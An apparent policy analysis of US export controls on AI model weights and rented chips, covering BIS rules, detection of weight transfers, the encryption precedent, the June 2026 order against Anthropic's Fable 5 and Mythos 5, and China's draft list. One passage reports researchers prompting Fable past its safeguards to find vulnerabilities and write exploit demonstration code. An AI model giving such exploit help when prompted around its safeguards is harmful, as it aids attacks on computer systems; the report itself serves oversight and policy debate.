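A Chinese company that publishes a model from Beijing or Johor has no First Amendment rights of its own. The Supreme Court held in 2020, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The rule applies even to organisations closely linked to American ones, so a company could not gain those rights for its Malaysian subsidiary by opening an office in California.

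People in the United States might still object on their own behalf. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Supreme Court cases that protect Americans' right to receive information and ideas regardless of their source. In one of them, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Barthold's argument concerns what AI systems produce, and extending it to weights would take a further step. But an American researcher who wanted to download K3 would have a better claim than Moonshot. So would an American website that hosts models, since it would be distributing the file.

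How much the First Amendment matters depends on what the government restricts. A licence requirement for sending secret weights from Malaysia to Shanghai involves no American speaker or audience, but a ban on publishing the same weights would affect thousands of American users. The First Amendment is therefore a fairly small obstacle to closing the rental gap with a weight control, and a larger one to stopping companies from escaping that control by publishing. Even without the First Amendment, the United States would have no practical way to stop a Chinese company from uploading the weights to a Chinese website.

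### What is left to control?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a model trained on rented chips, three chokepoints are obvious candidates.

Controls on compute apply before training, when someone has to sell or rent out the cluster. Refusing the sale or rental works whether the developer means to keep the model secret or publish it. This is a considerable advantage over a control on weights, which a developer can escape after training by publishing them.

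Running a published model also requires chips, so chip controls still limit how widely China can use it, though they do much less to limit a military laboratory with few users.

A company may improve a published model and keep the improved version unpublished. A weight control could then apply to that version if a new rule set a lower allowance than the 2025 rule did, at least for companies headquartered in China.

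### The encryption precedent

US export controls on encryption once covered even files that were already public. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, as a printed book, which anyone could lawfully take abroad and scan. When the Commerce Department took over the controls at the end of 1996, it still allowed printed code to be exported freely but required a licence for electronic copies of the same code, even if they were already public.

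The government gave up most of these controls in January 2000. Under a version of the later rules reproduced by Casemine, a legal database, people could export publicly available encryption source code under a licence exception if they told the government where the code was. They did not have to ask for permission, and the exception applied even if the author charged companies a fee to use the code in commercial products. A similar rule for weights would be easy to follow and to defend in court, but BIS would learn little from it beyond what was already in the news.

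With both encryption software and model weights, a single upload makes a file available everywhere, and export controls fall hardest on domestic developers, who are the easiest to punish. Foreign alternatives also weaken the controls. By the late 1990s, companies and volunteers outside the United States offered strong encryption, and Chinese developers now offer strong open models.

The comparison with encryption fails in other ways. A programmer could write a good encryption program from a description of the method, but reproducing a large model takes a cluster of scarce chips. Encryption also ran on any home computer, which large models do not. Printing K3 would take nearly two billion pages, at one byte per weight and 3,000 characters a page. These differences make secret weights easier to control than encryption was, and they leave chips as a chokepoint even after the weights are published.

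Delay also matters more for model weights than it did for encryption. A sound encryption method can stay useful for decades, so delaying its spread by a year achieved little, but a leading AI model may fall behind within months. If a weight control made a Chinese developer hesitate for half a year before publishing its best model, the model could lose much of its commercial value before it reached China.

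## Who could detect or stop a transfer of weights?

A company that keeps its model secret can also send the weights home without disclosing it. In that case, a control on weights works only if someone else notices the transfer or the company fears that someone will. BIS has had no general control on weights since November 2026, so the duties in this table come from the 2025 diffusion rule, the most likely starting point for a new control.

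| Party | What it can see | Its duty | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant that trained the model | The file, the training records and every copy | Classify the model and apply for a licence | A place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and the loss of foreign business |
| Data-centre operator | Chips in use, visitors and the volume of outgoing data | Ask about export plans (advice only); secure the weights if it has BIS approval | Liability for helping, and the loss of future chips |
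| Owner of the chips | Where the chips are and who rents them | Account for the chips if it has BIS approval | The loss of future chips |
| Host government | Travellers, parcels and company registers | None under US law | Trade measures and tighter limits on chips |
| BIS | Applications, reports, tips and any records it can obtain | Enforce the control | Criticism from Congress |

Only the tenant is sure to know about the transfer, and the tenant is also the party that has to apply for the licence. US export law generally relies on exporters to police themselves in this way. That is reasonable for an American company, because its managers can go to prison and a court can freeze its bank accounts. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia may have no managers or money in the United States.

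### Guarding against a thief, and against the owner

In 2025, BIS wrote detailed rules for securing stored weights against theft. The rules suit an American developer, which already wants to keep its weights from leaving. But when a foreign tenant transfers its own model to its home country, the party that would normally report the transfer is the one making it.

The rules, which AGORA reproduces, applied to data centres that BIS had approved in advance and to companies that received weights under the exception for allies. These companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an accredited outside firm attest to this every year. Approved data centres could not have windows in the server core, and needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They could not give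 unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting for continuing ties, which a Chinese tenant's own engineers would have had trouble passing.

Three of the duties dealt with the weights directly:

- The company had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- It had to work out how much data each interface to the weights needed to send for its "legitimate functionality", monitor that rate and make it impossible to exceed.
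- If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights through it within six months, it could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

The six-month test sets a speed threshold so low that almost every connection exceeds it. A one-terabyte model would leak completely in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home broadband. In text, that is about 16,000 tokens per second, or roughly 300 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. Any popular chatbot sends more than this, but it can pass the test because it has no function for copying the model file, while a general-purpose connection at the same speed would fail.

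These precautions against theft are sensible, but even a developer that wants to stop a thief can be slow to notice one. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the engineer began uploading confidential files in May 2022, and Google did not notice until December 2023. The files described chips and data-centre software, not weights.

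The same precautions do little against a tenant. Dedicated storage keeps other customers away from the file, but the tenant still has it. A limit based on legitimate functionality doesn't help either, since downloading one's own work is clearly legitimate. A strict limit on transfer speed could slow the export enough to matter. At 63 kilobytes per second, sending the model to Shanghai would take half a year, compared with 2.2 hours on an ordinary one-gigabit line. But the landlord would have to impose that limit on the customer who is paying for the cluster, and would also have to stop the customer's engineers from leaving with a drive. Unless every landlord had to do the same, the customer would rent elsewhere.

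### What the landlord can see

A data-centre operator knows how many chips a tenant uses and how much data it sends out, but usually can't tell what the data is. The finished weights of a one-terabyte model would hardly stand out in the traffic of a team that backs up a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another site every day. If the tenant encrypts its traffic, as any careful company does, the operator sees only the volume and the destination, and the data may be forwarded from there.

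A government could require operators to inspect what their customers send. It would then have to ban customers from encrypting their data or make them hand over the keys. Banks and hospitals that rent computing power would also object, for good reasons. The rule would also create new places from which a thief could steal an American model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has so far preferred to make companies check who the user is. Its January 2026 licence policy for certain chips going to China requires the recipient to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. Red flag 28 in the diffusion rule and the November 2026 rule's due diligence requirements take the same approach. Such checks can reveal that a tenant is Chinese, but they do not track where the model's weights are sent.

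They also depend on an operator that wants to know. In the Malaysian case, the data centre operator suggested working through a local firm. Operators earn their money from tenants, so they gain nothing by finding a reason to turn one away unless they risk losing something worth more than that tenant's business.

The chips in a data center often belong to someone other than its operator, such as a company that leases space there. Under the diffusion rule, the owner of the chips applied to BIS for approval, and the operator needed its own approval if it was a separate company. Approved companies had to report every six months where their chips were, keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them. Those with approval for a single country also had to list their current customers. Such records would give BIS a good lead by showing who had rented enough chips for a very large training run,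 but they would not show where the model went afterwards.

The owner sees less of the tenant's work than the operator does, but may be easier to pressure. The hardware planned for ByteDance's project in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, and an owner on that scale has to buy the next generation of chips to stay in business. BIS can threaten that supply wherever the owner is based. Chip suppliers can also apply pressure. Nvidia announced expanded export-control programmes on 30 November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

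### The host country

Customs officers are the only officials likely to encounter model weights in transit, and only if someone carries them, because data sent by cable does not pass through customs. An officer who opened a suitcase of encrypted drives could not tell what they held, and would need a local law to justify keeping them. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, but the permit covers hardware, so weights could still leave without one.

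Washington can try to give host governments a reason to care. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. These threats concern access to computing power, but BIS could make the same threats as part of a control on weights.

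The United States also has an older tool, the end-use check, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that an item is where it should be. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* notes that, under rules from October 2022, the United States may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block these visits. The visits work well for chips, which an inspector can count, but they are nearly useless for weights, because copying a file from Johor to Shanghai leaves the original in place and the inspector finds nothing missing.

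### How much can BIS do?

BIS can demand records from companies under US jurisdiction, but it cannot search a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent. It is also small for the range of goods it controls. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and no long-term plan for its workforce.

BIS has been trying to grow since then, with mixed results. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million from BIS, or 10.5 per cent of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), partly to more than double its network of export control officers abroad. It got $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), so it has presumably hired fewer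 people than it wanted.

BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 38 specialised engineers, who would advise on licensing and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. A case about weights would need such witnesses to explain to a judge how one model was derived from another.

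More agents may not mean more attention to weights. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. An agency that has to earn back its budget will prefer defendants who can pay, and a Malaysian shell company cannot. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. That is a drawback for controlling weights, since BIS would rely on data-centre operators to recognise and report suspicious customers.

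### When an encrypted file is not an export

A general provision of the export regulations, § 734.18, makes the government's task harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat sending, carrying or storing technology or software as an export, reexport or transfer if four conditions hold:

- The file is not a state secret.
- It is encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable all the way from the sender's own secure network to the intended recipient's, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
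- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, or in Russia.

Under § 734.18, the sender and the recipient can be the same person, and data passing through a country over the internet does not count as stored there. A company can therefore keep an encrypted backup in Frankfurt without having to determine whether it has exported anything to Germany. The provision would have applied to weights, because BIS classed them as technology and the diffusion rule left § 734.18 unchanged.

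Encrypting the file to this standard would not have helped a tenant send its model to Shanghai, because the file would end up in storage in China. A Chinese tenant that moved its weights from Malaysia to its own office in Singapore would ordinarily have needed a licence. If it encrypted the file to this standard, the move itself would not have been a reexport. But § 734.15 requires the same authorisation for using a key to reveal controlled technology as for exporting it, so the tenant could still have needed a licence to decrypt the file inside its Singapore office.

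A data-centre operator that holds the tenant's keys can see what is leaving, but under the condition about third parties, a tenant that hands over its keys can lose the exemption. The exemption therefore favours arrangements in which the operator sees nothing, which are good practice for protecting an American lab's backups but unhelpful for watching a tenant. A new weight control could leave § 734.18 alone for most companies and withdraw it for companies headquartered in China. That would simplify the law but would not make the file any easier to see.

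### Could anyone prove it afterwards?

Suppose BIS suspects that a chatbot in Shanghai runs on a model trained in Johor. Weights contain no record of where or on which chips they were trained. If investigators had the file, its number format might indicate the generation of Nvidia chip used, but it would not show which country the chip was in.

They could also use a model's training compute as evidence. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would have needed about 800 eight-chip H100 servers for three months, so if its developer had nowhere near that many in China, it probably trained the model abroad. This argument would have been stronger if the chip controls had worked better. Nanos, Patel and Sherman count 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be around a million H100s, so a developer could plausibly say that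 it had obtained 6,400 of them there.

Comparing files would be far more convincing. Two separate training runs start from different random numbers and end with very different weights, even if the finished models behave alike. If BIS obtained a checkpoint from the landlord's backups and a copy of the model in China, an expert could usually show that one came from the other, even after fine-tuning. But BIS would rarely have both files, because the model is closed. It could question the chatbot and look for shared quirks in the answers. However, a model distilled from the one in Johor would show many of the same quirks, and sending the Johor model's answers home did not require a licence for weights.

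The remaining evidence comes from leases, invoices, access logs and internal messages, which can show who trained a model and where it went, and from former employees who can explain them. A large training run involves so many people that it is hard to keep secret. The Malaysian case came to light through such evidence about three months after the engineers' trip. But the Wall Street Journal did not name the Chinese company, and BIS would have to identify it before punishing it.

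A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not have broken any rule. BIS could therefore list a Chinese developer for taking a model home even without an export control on weights. With a published rule, though, companies would know in advance what to avoid, and the listing would look less arbitrary.

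### Which penalties reach a company with no US assets?

Fines are the weakest penalty. Whatever their size, they make no difference to a company from which the United States cannot collect. In a civil case BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. A company that sends a file to its own head office has not sold anything, so the value of the transaction could be disputed. If BIS used the cost of the rental, 2,400 chips for three months at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would come to about $10.5 million, and the maximum fine to about $21 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and that a pending bill could raise fines further.

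BIS has won its large settlements from companies that needed American goods or did business in the United States:

- **ZTE, 2018.** BIS cut off the Chinese telecoms company's American supplies after it made false statements about an earlier case over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the ban lifted.
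- **Seagate, April 2023.** The company, which had its main offices in California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei. BIS had jurisdiction over the drives through a foreign direct product rule.
- **Cadence, July 2025.** The Californian maker of chip-design software agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had used another name.

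None of these cases involved weights. Seagate's is the closest legal parallel, since a control on a model made in Malaysia would also depend on a direct product rule. ZTE's case shows how badly losing supplies can hurt a Chinese company, but a Chinese AI developer today has less to lose because it already needs a licence for advanced chips. BIS added the Chinese developer Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, and Chang reported in June 2026 that Zhipu was among the companies leading the push towards trillion-parameter models.

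A listing would still hurt a developer with foreign customers. The American cloud companies that host Moonshot's K3, for example, might well drop a partner on the Entity List. The list is less effective against a corporate group with many subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule to extend some listings to the affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

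### Deterrence without detection

A company may obey export controls even if it thinks it probably won't be caught. If it has $5 billion of foreign business at stake, a one-in-fifty chance of losing all of it costs as much on average as a certain fine of $100 million. Its banks, auditors and foreign partners may also ask it to certify in writing that it complies with US export law, and each false certification creates another document and another person who knows about the violation. A firm registered in Kuala Lumpur for one training run has no such business to lose, so deterrence depends on threatening its parent company, whose name may not appear on any lease.

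Even where BIS can't find a customer's parent company, it can find the operator and the owner of the chips, who have a fixed address and expensive hardware and will want more chips. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, called the penalties of earlier years "anemic" in the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, and a tougher agency might hold operators and owners responsible for what their customers do with a model. Since they cannot see the weights leave, the cautious ones would refuse large Chinese customers, including those that meant to keep their models in Malaysia, and the control on weights would then work as a control on rental.

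## How did governments restrict the export of models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against finished AI models for the first time. It restricted one American company, Anthropic, through a private letter and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. In October the Chinese government proposed a list of AI technologies that companies would need permission to export. Both governments tried to control what left their own country, whereas a backstop to controls on chip rental has to cover models made in other countries.

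Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable, which was on general sale, has extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to defend computer systems.

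A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer.

### Eighteen days in June

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence to export either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the requirement as covering exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The order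 therefore applied to a customer in London, a visiting foreign student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a think tank commentary, explains that people register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone.

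Lutnick relaxed the order in two further letters:

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign destination and foreign person | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The list of 26 June contained more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). In the last letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for releasing future models (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs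 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable on 1 July.

Some foreign users lost a tool they depended on. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the loss of trust abroad will be hard to repair. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the next day and promised customers borderless access, and that a Japanese lab advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". They treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising probably was a response, but large models take a long time to train, so work on the models must have been well under way before the order.

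Graylin and Rosenwasser also write that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at the leading labs access to their own models, since up to 70 per cent of the labs' technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. The ban would still have been a serious problem for Anthropic, and Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction two weeks later.

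### Why did the Commerce Department act?

The legal reason Lutnick gave in the letter was possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He did not give the facts behind this reason or explain what had made the risk more serious three days after the release.

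One official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

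In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It reports that every other model it later tested on the same exploit also succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping Fable from China would not have denied China any capability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards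 before and after it added one to block Amazon's technique, and agreed both times that they were extremely strong.

The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had ignored a warning. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it. Both this and the officials' account could be true if the approval came before anyone in government saw Amazon's report. The public evidence about the technique favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the Commerce Department has published no technical findings.

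### A licence requirement for one company

Most US export controls apply to anyone who exports a listed item. BIS can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and can cover any item subject to the EAR, including one with no ECCN of its own. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

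Egan's analysis in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, appeared before the letter was public. Egan assumed, wrongly, that BIS was using its power over activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, the basis for many of its letters about chips. Egan's main argument, which does not depend on that assumption, is that such letters are an ordinary tool but this one was unprecedented in breadth. Earlier letters dealt with specific trading partners, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. Egan also objected that private orders leave other developers guessing what the threat is and how to avoid the same treatment.

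Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

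The military intelligence provision is a poor match for an order that also covered users in Canada and Japan. The government could argue that any foreign customer might pass the model's answers on to Beijing, but American customers, who needed no licence, might do the same, as R Street points out.

The section of the Act that contains the emerging-technology provision also sets out an interagency and public notice process. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not have to go through the process for licence applications. This does not fully answer the question, which was about the process for identifying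 a new technology to control.

The department's more obvious option was ECCN 4E091, the unenforced classification for weights, which was still in the regulations. Using it would have meant reviving a Biden administration rule that the department had publicly condemned, and applying it to Anthropic's competitors as well. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for all developers.

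Officials have since treated the letter as a warning to the rest of the industry. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in October that export controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026). Using export controls this way supervises American developers and has little to do with where a Chinese company keeps its weights.

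### Does using a model export it?

To justify the order, the government has to identify something that a foreign user of Fable receives and the regulations control.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights are the clearest candidate for export control because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

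The model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. If Fable explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, for example, that explanation might be an export of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

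The government could also argue that access to a model is itself a "release" of it, and so a deemed export when the user is a foreigner in the United States. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing make this argument difficult, as does its 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

The government's best reply is that access to a model may reveal a good deal, because customers can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code. An expert can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. This is a good legal comparison, but distillation is probably the greater worry in practice, since developers already use it widely to build competing products.

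Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous capability, it was cautious to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it does not explain why access is an export.

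Even if a court accepted that giving someone access to a model releases it, Anthropic could have argued that Fable fell under the exclusion for published software, which Harvard Law Review suggests as a defence, because it was selling access to the general public. The government would then have had to explain how selling access can release a model to every foreign customer without also publishing it. This defence would not have helped with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

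No court settled any of these points. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. Anthropic never sued over the order. The Commerce Department could therefore still send a similar letter, and the recipient would have to obey it or go to court.

### The ENFORCE Act

Some members of Congress had thought for years that the government's powers over AI models were too uncertain. In 2024 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, which would have given BIS explicit authority to require licences for exporting AI systems, but Congress did not pass it.

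According to *AI Export Controls*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum, the bill's supporters worried that BIS could control advanced chips but had no clear legal framework for controlling the AI systems trained on them. In one example, Chinese researchers linked to the army had used Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made public, to build a tool for processing military intelligence.

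The bill would have covered systems with high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and systems that someone could foreseeably modify to reach that performance. BIS could also have regulated what Americans do, for example by requiring US labs to run security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military.

The American Action Forum thought the definition was too broad, because face recognition used at an airport can also serve military surveillance. It also expected long waits for licences and new burdens on universities, where foreign students earn more than half of the master's and doctoral degrees in computer science.

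A law like this would have made the June order easier to defend, but it might not have settled whether a user in Canada receives an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House passed in January 2026, was meant to address access over a network. Mayer Brown reads that bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power that Lutnick used five months later.

The ENFORCE Act's authority over Americans might have mattered more for the gap in controls on rented compute. An American cloud company or engineer has to follow US law when helping a Chinese customer that rents compute in Malaysia, even if that customer never deals with the US government.

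### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

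The list is still a draft, but until a final version comes into force, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft is closer to a control on weights than Lutnick's letter was. Deploying a closed model overseas usually means copying its weights to a foreign server, while serving foreign customers from a server in China does not. Under the draft, a developer in Hangzhou could therefore serve customers in Jakarta from home, but would need permission to install a restricted model in Singapore to serve them. BIS drew roughly the same distinction in its old cloud opinions, but Lutnick ignored it.

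The draft's exemption for open-source releases leaves the same loophole as the 2025 US rule did. Moonshot's K3 is already public, so American cloud companies can presumably keep running it. The draft would matter more to Alibaba and ByteDance if they wanted to run their closed models in data centres overseas.

A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia and brings the weights home is importing them, so a Chinese export control wouldn't stop it. But if the final version of the list includes training methods, a company might need Beijing's permission to do what the engineers in the Malaysian case did and take its training program to a rented cluster abroad.

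### Could a letter stop a tenant in Malaysia?

The June case shows that the US government can restrict a named model within a day, without a new rule or a threshold of training operations. It would be much harder to restrict a powerful closed model that a Chinese company was about to finish in Johor, even if BIS learned about it.

An "is informed" letter can only cover an item subject to the EAR. The letter could cover Fable and Mythos, which belonged to an American company and were on servers in the United States. For a model trained in Malaysia, BIS would generally have to restore the product rule for weights before it could send the letter. BIS could instead write to the chip supplier to restrict future deliveries to the data centre, but this hardware control would not stop the tenant from sending the weights.

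The letter also works only if the recipient has a reason to obey it. Anthropic complied within hours, although it thought the order was wrong. It is based in San Francisco, had confidentially filed to go public, and was valued at more than $900 billion. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur has far less to lose by ignoring such an order.

Even if a tenant obeyed a weight control, its compliance would be hard to verify. Every customer noticed when Anthropic switched its models off, but a tenant complies with a weight control by not copying a file, and outsiders can't tell whether it has copied the file secretly.

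A letter from BIS would be more useful if the Chinese company had rented its chips in Virginia. The weights would then be on US territory and subject to the regulations, and BIS could order both the company and its cloud provider not to send them to China without a licence. This would also avoid the argument about access, because sending the weights out of the country is plainly an export. BIS would still have to learn about the model before the weights left, and the company would have no obligation to report it.

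## What would a weight control add now that remote access is restricted?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this requirement as § 744.24 of the export regulations, in the same rule that removed the classification for weights. A new weight control would therefore mainly help in cases that § 744.24 misses.

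### How the licence works

The licence under § 744.24 still covers the chips rather than their rental, but BIS now looks at who will use the chips over a network. A supplier needs the licence if the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, to customers headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so avoiding asking does not by itself protect a supplier. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

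Chips often change use after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a company from Shanghai. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster explain that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, and that a foreign-made server containing the chips remains subject to the controls no matter how small the American share of its value.

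The 90-day period for data centres that already served such customers ends on 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Those that keep serving them without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company would have faced under the 2025 weight control.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone, because it thinks they pose less of a threat.

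A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Chinese-owned buyers in those countries already needed a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023.

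### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit equals about 330 B200s. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) puts the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, below 21,000, which is consistent with the H100 figure.

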